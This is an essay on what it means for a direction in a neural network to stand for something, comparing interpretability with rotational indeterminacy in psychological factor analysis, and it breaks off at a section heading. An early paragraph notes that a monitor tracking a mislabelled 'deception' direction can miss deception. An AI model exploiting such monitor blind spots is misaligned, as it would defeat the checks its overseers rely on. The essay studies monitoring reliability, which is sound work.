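# Basis Choice and the Meaning of Directions in Neural Networks

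## What does it mean to say that a direction in a model stands for something?

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A language model does this for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the text it receives, and ends with a score for each token that could come next. The numbers in between result from training, not from human design, and interpretability research tries to work out what they stand for. Much of this work involves naming directions. A researcher finds a line through the space of possible number lists, calls it "truth" or "sadness" or "the assistant", and then measures where the model's current list falls along that line or shifts the list along it.

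*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's aims. A monitor that follows a direction called "deception", or an audit that finds little activity along it, is only as reliable as that name is accurate. If the direction tracks something that merely accompanied deception in the researcher's examples, the monitor can miss deception that occurs without it.

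### Activation vectors and their axes

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers in a network at one layer for one input position. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Activation vectors in language models have hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, too many to picture, but the same geometry applies.

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which every layer reads from and adds to a vector called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the vector with which a token enters the model and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer contains *neurons*, typically four times as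 many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries and applying a simple nonlinear function.

A *direction* is a line through the origin of activation space. Any nonzero vector along the line specifies it, whatever its length, but which way the vector points matters to a label, since one end of a line may be "female" and the other "male". A *basis* is a set of axes in which every activation vector has exactly one list of coordinates. To *project* an activation vector onto a direction is to drop a perpendicular from the vector's tip to the line and measure how far along the line it lands. This position is the ordinary *inner product* of the activation with a vector of length one along the direction, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. More generally, an inner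 product is any rule that defines lengths and angles, and therefore determines projections, and there are others besides the ordinary one. A *rotation* is a change of axes that keeps all lengths and angles.

The activation vector (3, 1) extends three units along the first axis and one along the second. If both axes turn anticlockwise by 45 degrees, the first points along (0.707, 0.707) and the second along (−0.707, 0.707). Projecting the vector onto these new axes gives its new coordinates, 3 × 0.707 + 1 × 0.707 ≈ 2.83 and −3 × 0.707 + 1 × 0.707 ≈ −1.41. The vector itself stays the same. Its length in either set of coordinates is √(9 + 1) = √(8 + 2) ≈ 3.16, and turning the axes back recovers (3, 1) exactly.

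Naming the axes creates a problem. Suppose the vector describes a book review, with the first old axis measuring how favourable the review is and the second how formal. Then (3, 1) is a very favourable review in a slightly formal tone. The first new axis points towards favourable and formal, which we can call "courteous praise". The negative end of the second new axis points towards favourable and informal, which we can call "breezy praise". In these axes, the same review is a good deal of courteous praise with half as much breezy praise. Both descriptions of the vector are correct, but they suggest quite different accounts of what the model represents.

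Changing the axes makes no difference to a later layer's output if the layer's weights are rotated to match. Suppose the layer reads the favourable coordinate. In the old axes its weights are (1, 0), and it gets 3. In the new axes its weights are (0.707, −0.707), which applied to (2.83, −1.41) also give 3. Elhage and colleagues make this point about the whole residual stream, where rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In a neuron layer, however, rotating the axes can change the result, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate. A common one sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. In the old axes it leaves (3, 1) unchanged, but in the new ones it turns (2.83, −1.41) into (2.83, 0), which is (2, 2) in the old coordinates and so represents a different review. Axes that the architecture or the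 training treats differently from other directions form a *privileged basis*. Training can privilege axes that the architecture does not, as Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports for the residual stream.

Researchers can also derive the axes from data by collecting many activation vectors and subtracting their average. The first *principal component* is the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. These axes depend on the sample, so the method is less objective than it looks. For example, if the favourable reviews in a collection also tend to be the formal ones, and the two qualities vary equally, the first principal component is exactly the 45-degree axis, "courteous praise".

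### The linear representation hypothesis

Naming a direction assumes that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized a version of this idea in which each feature *i* has a direction Wᵢ and is present to some degree xᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over the features present. The features may be very complicated functions of the input, but the step from features to activation vector has to be linear. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

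There is reason to expect networks to store features linearly, since most of their arithmetic is linear and this makes linear storage easy to write and read. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) derive linear storage from the architecture. They argue that if a fixed matrix can recover a feature in every context, the relevant part of the activation must lie in the same subspace in every context. This conclusion is close to the premise, which already assumes that a fixed linear map recovers the feature. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. That output reached about 95% accuracy, while a *linear probe* (a weighted sum fitted to predict a property from activation vectors) reached about 20% on the same hidden states. In some runs the model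 happened to arrange its numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe also succeeded. A network can evidently hold an answer in a form that a linear probe misses, provided no later part of the network needs the answer in linear form.

Even where the hypothesis holds, the sum does not determine its parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a plain sum of concept vectors, but the book review's (3, 1) equals both (3, 0) + (0, 1) and (2, 2) + (1, −1). Superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, adds to this ambiguity. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks that represented five features in two dimensions, provided that each feature was rarely active. If a model had separate directions for favourable, formal, courteous praise and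 breezy praise, the same review could also be written as 2 units of favourable plus 1.41 of courteous praise, or in infinitely many other ways. Choosing between them requires a further rule, such as the preference for few active entries in a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions.

Some researchers use the linear representation hypothesis to claim more than others do. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial fraction of the works they classified use the hypothesis mainly to justify linear methods. They adopt a distinction from Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The strong reading says that all features are linear directions, which is false because some recurrent networks,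 for instance, store a token's position in onion-like concentric layers. The weak reading says that some features are linear directions. No counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis doesn't cover that feature.

Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, place in the model, feature and dataset. Older word-embedding results support this. One well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one. The researchers' demand is sensible. It also shows how little the general hypothesis supports any particular label, since the fact that some directions represent features is no evidence that a given direction represents deception.

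### Three uses of "means"

A researcher who says that a direction means X may be making one or more of three claims. The first is that an activation's projection onto the direction predicts whether X is present. The second is that moving the activation along the direction changes X in the output. The third is that the model itself uses the direction for X when nobody intervenes on its activations.

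All three can differ in the book review example. Suppose the model outputs a star rating equal to the favourable coordinate, and formal reviews in the researcher's sample are nearly always favourable. A probe on the formality direction then predicts the rating well, but pushing the activation along that direction doesn't change the rating. Pushing along the 45-degree axis raises the rating by about 0.71 stars per unit, because each unit adds about 0.71 to the favourable coordinate. But the model has no separate mechanism for courteous praise, which affects the rating only through the favourable coordinate.

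Reading is the easiest to establish and the weakest. Activations can be projected onto any direction, even a random one, so the projection counts as evidence only if it predicts X, and it may do so only because it tracks something correlated with X. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a collection in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe trained on it could conflate language with gender. The same problem can affect steering vectors, which are added to activations to change behaviour. Researchers often find a steering vector by contrasting texts with and without the concept, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that co-occur in those texts can contaminate it.

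Park and colleagues distinguish measurement (reading a concept from a model) from intervention (changing it). Their third notion is that the differences between paired words ("woman" minus "man", "queen" minus "king") all lie along one line. They prove that a suitable choice of inner product unifies the three notions. This links reading and changing, but as Lee and colleagues point out, the proof covers only the last layer, just before the model scores its next token. In other layers, each notion needs its own evidence. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims, partly because the vector added to change a model and the weights used to read from it are different mathematical objects, even when a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

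Neuroscientists and philosophers also distinguish between information that can be read from a system and information that the system uses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes three senses of representation. In the loosest, anything that carries information about X represents X, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires the information to be in a form the system could use, which is usually tested with linear decoding. The strictest requires the system to actually use the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues stress that linear decoding, however accurate, cannot establish this.

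Lee and colleagues accept that a direction stands for something if an intervention on the activation produces the corresponding change in the output. This is much better evidence than a probe provides, but it does not quite show that the model ordinarily uses the direction that way. Adding a vector can produce an activation that no real input would produce, and the output may then change through a mechanism that plays no part when the model runs without intervention.

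### Subspace, axes and labels

Even good evidence for one of these claims may establish less than the direction's name suggests. Something is *identifiable* when the evidence determines it uniquely, up to stated harmless changes such as order or sign. A named direction involves three things, each of which may or may not be identifiable.

A claim about what a direction stands for can involve a subspace, a choice of axes and a set of labels. The *subspace* is the set of points reachable from the origin by adding multiples of a few given vectors, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. For example, an analysis might establish that a model with thousands of dimensions represents the tone of a review entirely within one plane. The *axes* are the directions used to describe positions within the subspace. The plane for tone could have one axis for favourable and another for formal,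 or one for courteous praise (favourable and formal) and another for breezy praise (favourable and informal). There is always a choice of axes when the subspace has two or more dimensions, whereas on a line only the axis's sign and scale can vary. The *labels* are the words a person attaches to the axes.

There can be good evidence that a subspace represents something without evidence for a particular choice of axes within it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. When they moved a model's hidden state along the circle, the output changed as they had predicted. This is good evidence that the plane containing the circle represents the day of the week, but it doesn't determine the axes. If the days are evenly spaced and the first axis passes through Monday, Monday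 has coordinates (1, 0) and Tuesday about (0.62, 0.78). If the axis passes through Tuesday instead, Tuesday has coordinates (1, 0), and there is no reason in the circle itself to prefer either choice. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that such a feature can still count as linear, provided that it combines with other features by addition and grows stronger by scaling. Each point on the circle then defines a ray with a fixed meaning, but no ray has a special status, and treating every ray as a feature would give infinitely many features. Olah leaves open whether some sets of axes are more natural than others.

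A direction can track a real property and still be mislabeled. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that had learned to distinguish true statements from false ones but did badly on negated statements, even after training on the positive counterparts and on other negated examples. The directions they found probably tracked some other property that correlated with truth in the training data, so "truth" was the wrong label.

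Sometimes several descriptions fit the data equally well. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain region that responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If carrying information is enough for representation, the region represents "a face or something face-like" and its responses are never wrong. Calling it a face detector that responds to outlets by mistake requires a view of what the region is for, which the recordings alone do not provide. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activity as representing something only if it could also misrepresent it.

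Researchers can also miss a direction that exists because they test for the wrong concepts. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes distinguished black stones from white in its hidden states with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead used probes to distinguish the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but the conversion flips with every move, so a direction that separates "mine" from "yours" does not separate black from white. If the researchers had tested only for colour, they might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

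## Why could psychologists not agree on which factors were real?

Psychologists faced the problem of naming axes in test scores decades before anyone looked for directions in a neural network. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than others. *Factor analysis* explains these correlations by supposing that a few unmeasured quantities, the *factors*, each contribute to many of the scores. Charles Spearman began this work in 1904 with a study of intelligence. Psychologists have argued ever since over whether factors such as "general intelligence" and "verbal ability" are properties of people or products of the analysis, and much of that argument is about how to choose the axes.

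### The factor model and its rotations

Let x be the list of one person's test scores, f the list of that person's factor values, and e the part of each score that the factors leave unexplained. The model is

x = Lf + e

where L is a table of *loadings*, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. A loading of 0.7 means that the test score rises by 0.7 units when the factor rises by one. In the simplest version every score and every factor has mean zero and variance one, the factors are uncorrelated with each other, and each test's unexplained part is uncorrelated with everything else in the model. Two tests can then correlate only through factors that they share. The covariances that the model implies are LL′ + D, where L′ is L with its rows and columns exchanged and D has the unexplained variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With variances of one, the covariance of two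 tests is also their correlation.

Now take any rotation R, for which RR′ is the identity matrix, and replace L with LR and f with R′f. The explained part of the scores stays the same, since LRR′f = Lf. The new factors still have variance one and are still uncorrelated. The implied covariances are

(LR)(LR)′ + D = LRR′L′ + D = LL′ + D

exactly as before. L and LR therefore fit any set of correlations equally well, however many people take the tests. This is *rotational indeterminacy*. Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2026), in *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models*, stress that it is more than a technicality, because different rotations can suggest different meanings for the factors.

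Four imaginary tests show how different the meanings can be. In the first two columns of loadings below, every test loads 0.7 on a general factor, and a second factor contrasts the verbal tests with the mathematical ones. The last two columns come from turning both axes by 45 degrees.

| Test | General | Contrast | Verbal | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
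| Reading | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Algebra | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Geometry | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The correlation between two tests is the sum, over all factors, of the products of their loadings. In the first set of axes, vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74, and vocabulary and algebra at 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. In the second set, vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.85² + 0.14² ≈ 0.74, and vocabulary and algebra at 2 × 0.85 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24. The correlations therefore can't show whether people differ in all-round ability and in whether they lean towards words or numbers, as the first set implies, or have two separate abilities, as the second implies.

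Adding tests does not reduce the freedom to rotate the factors, but it can help determine D, the unexplained variances. Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, points out that data from four tests do not determine D when there are two factors. The data almost certainly determine D once (p − m)² is greater than p + m, for p tests and m factors, so five tests are usually enough for two factors.

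### Spearman's general factor and Thurstone's primary abilities

Spearman's original theory did not have this problem because it had only one common factor, and rotation requires at least two. The theory was also testable. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, gives an example in which four tests load 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on one factor. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, such as 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the first two. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives 0.096 each time (0.48 × 0.20, 0.40 × 0.24 and 0.32 × 0.30). Spearman checked whether the differences between such products, the *tetrad differences*, were close to zero.

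The verbal and mathematical tests fail this check badly, because 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.55 while 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.06. Explaining them requires a second factor, which means the analyst must also choose the axes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Factor Analysis*, several of Spearman's contemporaries worked on adding more factors to the model. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone extended this work furthest in *The Vectors of Mind* (1935), which also proposed a rule for choosing among the rotations.

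Thurstone's rule, called *simple structure*, was to turn the axes until each test depends on few of the factors. The rationale is that a vocabulary test should draw on some mental abilities but not others. A general factor on which every test loads 0.7 is about as far from this as possible, so the verbal and mathematical axes fit the rule better. Thurstone also allowed *oblique* factors, which may correlate with each other. In the example, if one axis passes through the two verbal tests and the other through the two mathematical ones, each test loads 0.86 on its own factor and exactly zero on the other, but the two factors correlate at 0.32. In one of his own analyses, Thurstone found an oblique simple structure for fifteen psychological tests, with three primary traits that were also correlated.

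Steiger suspects that once computers made rotation easy, users stopped asking whether there was any reason to expect simple structure. Ertel (2013), in *Factor analysis*, calls the principle erroneous from the beginning. That seems too strong, since some tests surely don't draw on some abilities. But simple structure also depends on which tests a researcher includes. Suppose the battery gains several tests of arithmetic word problems, which need reading and calculation equally. They load 0.85 on the general factor and zero on the contrast, or 0.60 on both the verbal and the mathematical factor. With enough of them, most of the tests lie along the general axis, and Thurstone's rule starts to favour the axes it had rejected, although nobody's abilities have changed.

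### Gould's charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked the general factor as a reification, meaning a quantity produced by an analysis but treated as a thing that exists apart from it. Rotation was central to his case. A general factor that dominates the tests in one set of axes disappears when the axes are rotated to another set that fits the data just as well, so the fit can't show that general intelligence is a thing in the head.

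This argument is right about correlations, but it applies equally to Thurstone's abilities, which disappear when the axes are rotated back. Thurstone might not have objected, since *The Vectors of Mind* describes scientific constructs, including those of physics, as human inventions for understanding nature. Gould's charge applies best to people who took a good fit as proof of a single mental power. According to the encyclopedia entry, the belief that one factor underlies every kind of performance has persisted in the wider culture, although it was never the predominant theory among psychologists.

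Defenders of general ability, notably John Carroll, replied that the general factor doesn't really vanish under Thurstone's rotation, because it reappears in the correlations between the oblique factors. In the example, verbal and mathematical ability correlate at 0.32, and a higher-level factor that loads 0.57 on each would account for this (0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32). Carroll's model of intelligence is a hierarchy of this kind, with narrow abilities at the bottom and general ability at the top.

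Real test scores behave similarly. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, reanalysed scores from 24 mental tests that 145 children at an Illinois elementary school took in the 1930s. They found four oblique factors, which they identified as verbal ability, speed and numerical ability, spatial and visual ability, and memory and recognition. The correlations between the factors ranged from 0.25 to 0.43. Spearman's check on these correlations gives three products of about 0.11, 0.13 and 0.11. These are close, so one higher factor would reproduce the correlations fairly well.

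This answers the claim that the general factor is simply an accident of rotation, but the higher factor is weaker than the one Spearman's side started with. In the four-test example, each test's loading on it is 0.86 × 0.57 ≈ 0.49, down from 0.7 in the original axes. General ability therefore accounts for 24% of the variance in each test instead of 49%, although both versions imply the same correlations. So even for someone who is sure that general ability exists, how much it matters depends partly on the chosen model.

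Even without a choice of axes, a factor might not correspond to a single cause. Johnson describes factor analysis as an application of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated phenomena should have some shared cause. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman's, saw that every pair of tests could share causes without any one cause being common to all the tests. Suppose the mind has a hundred independent elements and each test draws on a random fifty of them. Any two tests then share about 25 elements and correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests fit a one-factor model well, with loadings of about 0.71, yet there is probably no element that all ten use. In this case, the "general factor" summarizes the overlap between tests and does not correspond to a single thing in the mind, such as "mental energy."

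### Boxes, metals and random numbers

One way to judge a method is to try it on data whose causes are known. Thurstone did this with measurements of boxes, where the underlying factors should be the boxes' three dimensions. Preacher and MacCallum recount that he used oblique axes, reasoning that a tall box is more likely than a short one to also be thick and wide. His solution was interpretable even though the factor model requires measurements to be linear functions of the factors, and some of his were not.

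Armstrong (1967) used boxes to make the opposite point in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*. A fictional operations researcher called Tom Swift, who knows no geometry, metallurgy or economics, receives 63 solid metal boxes. His staff take 11 measurements of each box, all of which depend on five quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift extracts principal components, keeps those that account for more variance than a single measurement does, and rotates them, keeping them at right angles. He gets three components, which account for 90.7% of the variance, and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. With nine more measurements, such as hardness and boiling point, he gets five components and names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

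The names are funny to the reader, who knows the real factors. Swift doesn't know them, and Armstrong complains that Swift can't judge his results without a theory stated in advance. When Swift keeps four components instead of three, he gets one each for thickness, width and length, and a fourth that combines density and cost. These four are much closer to the truth, but Armstrong points out that Swift has no reason to prefer them.

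Preacher and MacCallum replied that Armstrong had shown only what bad choices do. The way he generated the boxes made their dimensions correlated. Width could never be less than thickness, nor length less than width, and in 10,000 simulated boxes thickness and width correlated at 0.60. Axes at right angles could not match this. Armstrong's data were no longer available, so Preacher and MacCallum worked from a table of correlations that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had constructed by a similar procedure. Two standard methods for deciding the number of factors both gave four. With right-angled axes, the width measurement loaded 0.89 on its own component but also 0.38 on thickness and 0.24 on length. With oblique axes it loaded 1.02 on width, 0.03 on thickness and −0.12 on length. (Loadings above one are legitimate when factors correlate.)

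This defends the method well and partly answers Armstrong. Swift's worst mistake was to keep too few components, which is an error in choosing the subspace rather than the axes within it, and the standard methods correct it. Oblique rotation then finds the three dimensions. But Preacher and MacCallum chose four factors partly because that solution was easier to interpret than the five-factor one, and they could compare it with the known structure. Density and cost per pound also stayed together on one factor. Armstrong used only nine metals, and gold is both the densest and the most expensive of them, so the two properties hardly vary independently in the sample and no rotation can separate them.

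Factor analysis can also produce plausible factors from random data. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, treated random numbers as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits, and got factors that seemed meaningful and easy to interpret. Any measure of reliability would have shown that the results were worthless. The two also surveyed 46 recent papers in six journals and found that two-thirds provided no such measure.

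Armstrong recommends stating a theory in advance, but that is not enough protection if the analyst also uses the theory to choose the axes. In *target rotation*, the analyst writes down the loadings that a theory predicts and turns the axes to match them as closely as possible. John Horn showed in 1967 that this can produce the hypothesised factors from random data. With 20 tests, a predicted column of loadings is a vector in 20 dimensions. Five factors extracted from noise span a random five-dimensional subspace, and an analyst who can place each axis freely within it can typically find a direction whose cosine with the prediction is about √(5/20) = 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Extracting more factors improves the match.

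Psychologists still use prior beliefs to choose axes. Tuazon and colleagues' method rotates the axes until tests with similar meanings have similar loadings, judging similarity by, for example, the wording of questionnaire items. In their simulations it recovers the true factors better than the classical right-angled rotations, provided that similarity of meaning is a good guide to the true loadings. They also report close agreement between meanings and loadings in real questionnaires, and take this as evidence that the two are linked. Horn's result is a reason for some caution about this evidence, because the method chooses the axes that maximise agreement, so some agreement is guaranteed. The relevant baseline is the agreement the same method achieves when the item wordings are shuffled at random.

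### Factor scores are indeterminate too

Another problem, often confused with rotation, is that the tests do not determine how much of a factor each person has, even when there is only one factor and its loadings are certain. In Johnson's example the loadings are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The best estimate of a person's factor score is a weighted sum of their four test scores. Across people, this sum has a variance of 0.74, but the factor must have a variance of one. Each candidate for the factor is therefore the weighted sum plus a remainder, which can be any variable that has a variance of 0.26 and is uncorrelated with the tests. The mathematician Edwin Wilson noticed this in the 1920s.

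Two candidates whose remainders differ only in sign correlate at 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Both satisfy every equation in the model, yet they would rank people quite differently. Louis Guttman used this worst case in 1955 to measure how indeterminate a factor is, which many saw as a serious threat to factor analysis. McDonald (1974), in *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy*, objected that a factor is a single, uniquely defined variable whose values we cannot determine, so it makes no sense to ask how far two versions of it might differ.

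Maraun (1996), in *Metaphor Taken as Math*, sided with Guttman, arguing that a variable is a common factor if and only if it satisfies the model's equations, and that infinitely many variables do. On this view, insisting on a single hidden quantity adds a causal assumption that the equations do not contain. Critics replied that this reasoning would discredit nearly all psychological measurement along with factor analysis. They preferred to define a factor by a whole domain of behaviour, which the tests sample. Steiger, who with Peter Schönemann had long raised the indeterminacy problem, had already called this kind of solution circular, because nobody can say which unobserved tests belong to the domain without assuming the factor.

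Both sides had valid arguments, but in practice the problem shrinks as the number of tests grows. With forty tests of the same quality instead of four, the variance of the best estimate rises from 0.74 to about 0.97, and the most dissimilar candidates correlate at 0.93. Adding tests does not, however, settle which rotation to choose.

Of the two problems, only rotation applies to directions in a neural network. A researcher can read an activation vector exactly, so its projection onto a direction contains no arbitrary remainder. Steiger makes the same distinction between factors and principal components, which are weighted sums of the measured variables.

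### Replication, prediction and causes

Psychologists who thought their factors were real often pointed to replication. For example, the five factors in the five-factor model of personality have turned up in many samples. *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* tested the model on 229 adults who had answered a widely used questionnaire, and found no more than five replicable factors. However, the scales did not have simple structure, and the expected loadings fitted the data poorly in a strict test. The researchers instead proposed target rotation, which means rotating the new factors towards the established ones, and then measuring how closely they matched.

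When a sixth factor fails to replicate, we learn something about the number of dimensions. Agreement on the axes is weaker evidence if the analyst has rotated one sample's factors to match another's, and the analyst needs to compare the match with what random data would give. Even two analyses that apply the same rule independently may agree because of the rule. On the four imaginary tests, any researchers who use Thurstone's criterion will find verbal and mathematical abilities, while any who look for the largest shared component will find a general ability.

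Prediction can't show which axes are real either. Suppose a school grade rises by 0.5 for each unit of the general factor and by 0.3 for each unit of the contrast. In the rotated axes, it rises by 0.57 per unit of verbal ability and 0.14 per unit of mathematical ability. Both versions predict the same grade for every pupil. The choice of axes matters only when predicting from a single factor. Verbal ability is then the best predictor of this grade, but general ability would do better for a grade that depended equally on verbal and mathematical ability.

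Evidence about causes can do more to settle the choice of axes, because it comes from outside the correlations. Hans Eysenck described personality with two main axes, extraversion and neuroticism. Jeffrey Gray accepted much the same plane but rotated the axes, so that one ran towards anxiety (neurotic and introverted) and the other towards impulsivity (neurotic and extraverted). He chose these axes because he thought the brain has one system that responds to signals of punishment and another that responds to signals of reward, and that people differ in how sensitive each system is. Psychologists of emotion have had a similar dispute about their axes.

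Suppose a drug lowers anxiety by one unit and leaves impulsivity unchanged. If Gray's axes lie at 45 degrees to Eysenck's, the same drug lowers neuroticism by 0.71 and raises extraversion by 0.71. Eysenck's axes can describe this change just as accurately. But if many drugs and injuries each moved people along only one of Gray's axes, Eysenck would have to explain why his two traits kept changing together in fixed proportions. Eysenck also had a biological theory, which linked extraversion to how easily the cortex becomes aroused, so appealing to biology could not settle the matter without evidence about which traits actually change separately.

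Even then, different causes may support axes from different pairs. A reading course could raise vocabulary and reading scores far more than the other two, which would support the verbal axis. A sleepless night could lower all four scores equally, which would support the general axis. These two axes are 45 degrees apart, so no pair of perpendicular axes contains both. A psychologist who wanted each cause to have its own axis would have to give up both Spearman's pair and the rotated one.

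## When do data single out one set of axes?

Rotating the factors leaves every correlation unchanged, but correlations only summarize the data. If two factors give each person a position on a plane, the positions of thousands of people form a cloud whose shape can reveal the axes when the correlations do not.

### Round clouds and streaks

Suppose the two factors are independent and Gaussian with the same variance. The cloud is then round, thinning out from the middle equally in every direction, so rotating it makes no detectable difference. Now suppose the factors are still independent, but each is zero for 90% of people. Then 81% of people sit exactly at the origin, 18% lie elsewhere on one of the axes, and only 1% lie off the axes. The cloud forms a cross that shows where the axes are.

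If the factors in the cross have equal variances, turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves the two coordinates uncorrelated, so correlations can't detect the turn. But the coordinates are no longer independent. Everyone on a streak now has two nonzero coordinates, so if one of a person's coordinates is nonzero, the other almost certainly is too.

Among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published this general result in 1860, in work on the motions of gas molecules. In two dimensions, independence means that the density at a point (x, y) is a function of x times a function of y. Rotational symmetry means that the density depends only on x² + y². Only an exponential function turns this sum into such a product, so the density is proportional to e^(−c(x² + y²)), which is a Gaussian in each direction.

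Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, use Maxwell's theorem to reopen the psychologists' dispute. Many statisticians had considered it settled since 1956, when Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Means, variances and correlations completely describe a Gaussian distribution, so once a model matches them, nothing else in the data can favour one set of axes. Data from any other distribution contain further information that can. The rotation proof is still correct, but it shows only that correlations are not enough to identify the axes.

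### Varimax and heavy tails

The most popular automatic rotation is *Varimax*, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. It turns the axes, keeping them at right angles, to maximise

V = Σₗ [mean(uₗ⁴) − mean(uₗ²)²]

where uₗ stands for the data points' coordinates on axis l. The bracket is the variance of the squared coordinates, which is large when a few coordinates are large and the rest are near zero. For a single point (x, y) at distance one from the origin, the fourth powers add up to x⁴ + y⁴ = 1 − 2x²y², and this is greatest when one of the coordinates is zero. Textbooks usually recommend such rotations because the results are easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng argue that Varimax also estimates the true factors, under conditions that they spell out.

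The main condition concerns *kurtosis*, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian. For example, a factor that is 0 for 90% of people, +1 for 5% and −1 for 5% has a variance of 0.1 and an average fourth power of 0.1, so its kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² = 10. Rotating the axes of two independent factors of this kind by 45 degrees gives new coordinates with a kurtosis of only 6.5 each, because a weighted sum of independent quantities is closer to a Gaussian than the quantities are.

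More generally, an axis that gives weight wᵢ to factor i, with the squared weights adding up to one, has a kurtosis of

3 + Σᵢ wᵢ⁴(κᵢ − 3)

where κᵢ is the kurtosis of factor i. The fourth powers of the weights add up to one only if the axis lies along a single factor, and to less otherwise. If every κᵢ is above 3, the total kurtosis over all axes is therefore highest on the true ones. When the components have equal variances, Varimax maximises exactly this total.

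When the factors have kurtosis below 3, Varimax rotates away from their axes. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 form a square cloud with obvious axes. Each factor has a kurtosis of 1.8, and projections onto the square's diagonals have a kurtosis of 2.4. Varimax favors higher kurtosis, so it returns the diagonals.

Rohe and Zeng apply Varimax to principal components. They prove that if the data are linear mixtures of k factors plus noise, the first k components recover the factors' subspace, given enough data. Within that subspace, the components are the standardised, decorrelated factors under an unknown rotation. Principal component analysis finds the subspace using only variances and covariances, but the points in it keep the rest of their shape, including any streaks, which Varimax can use to undo the rotation. If the factors are independent and all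 have kurtosis above 3, the estimates converge on the true factor values, up to order and sign.

Factors that are sparse enough meet the kurtosis condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that equals zero more than 5/6 of the time (but not always) has a kurtosis above 3, provided that its kurtosis is defined. If the variable only takes the values 0 and 1, being zero about 79% of the time is enough. This gives Thurstone's simple structure a statistical justification that he lacked. He advised analysts to plot the factors in pairs and look for "radial streaks", and warned that a figure with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". On Rohe and Zeng's account, he was using these plots to check by eye whether the cloud of points was round.

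### Newspaper articles and academic journals

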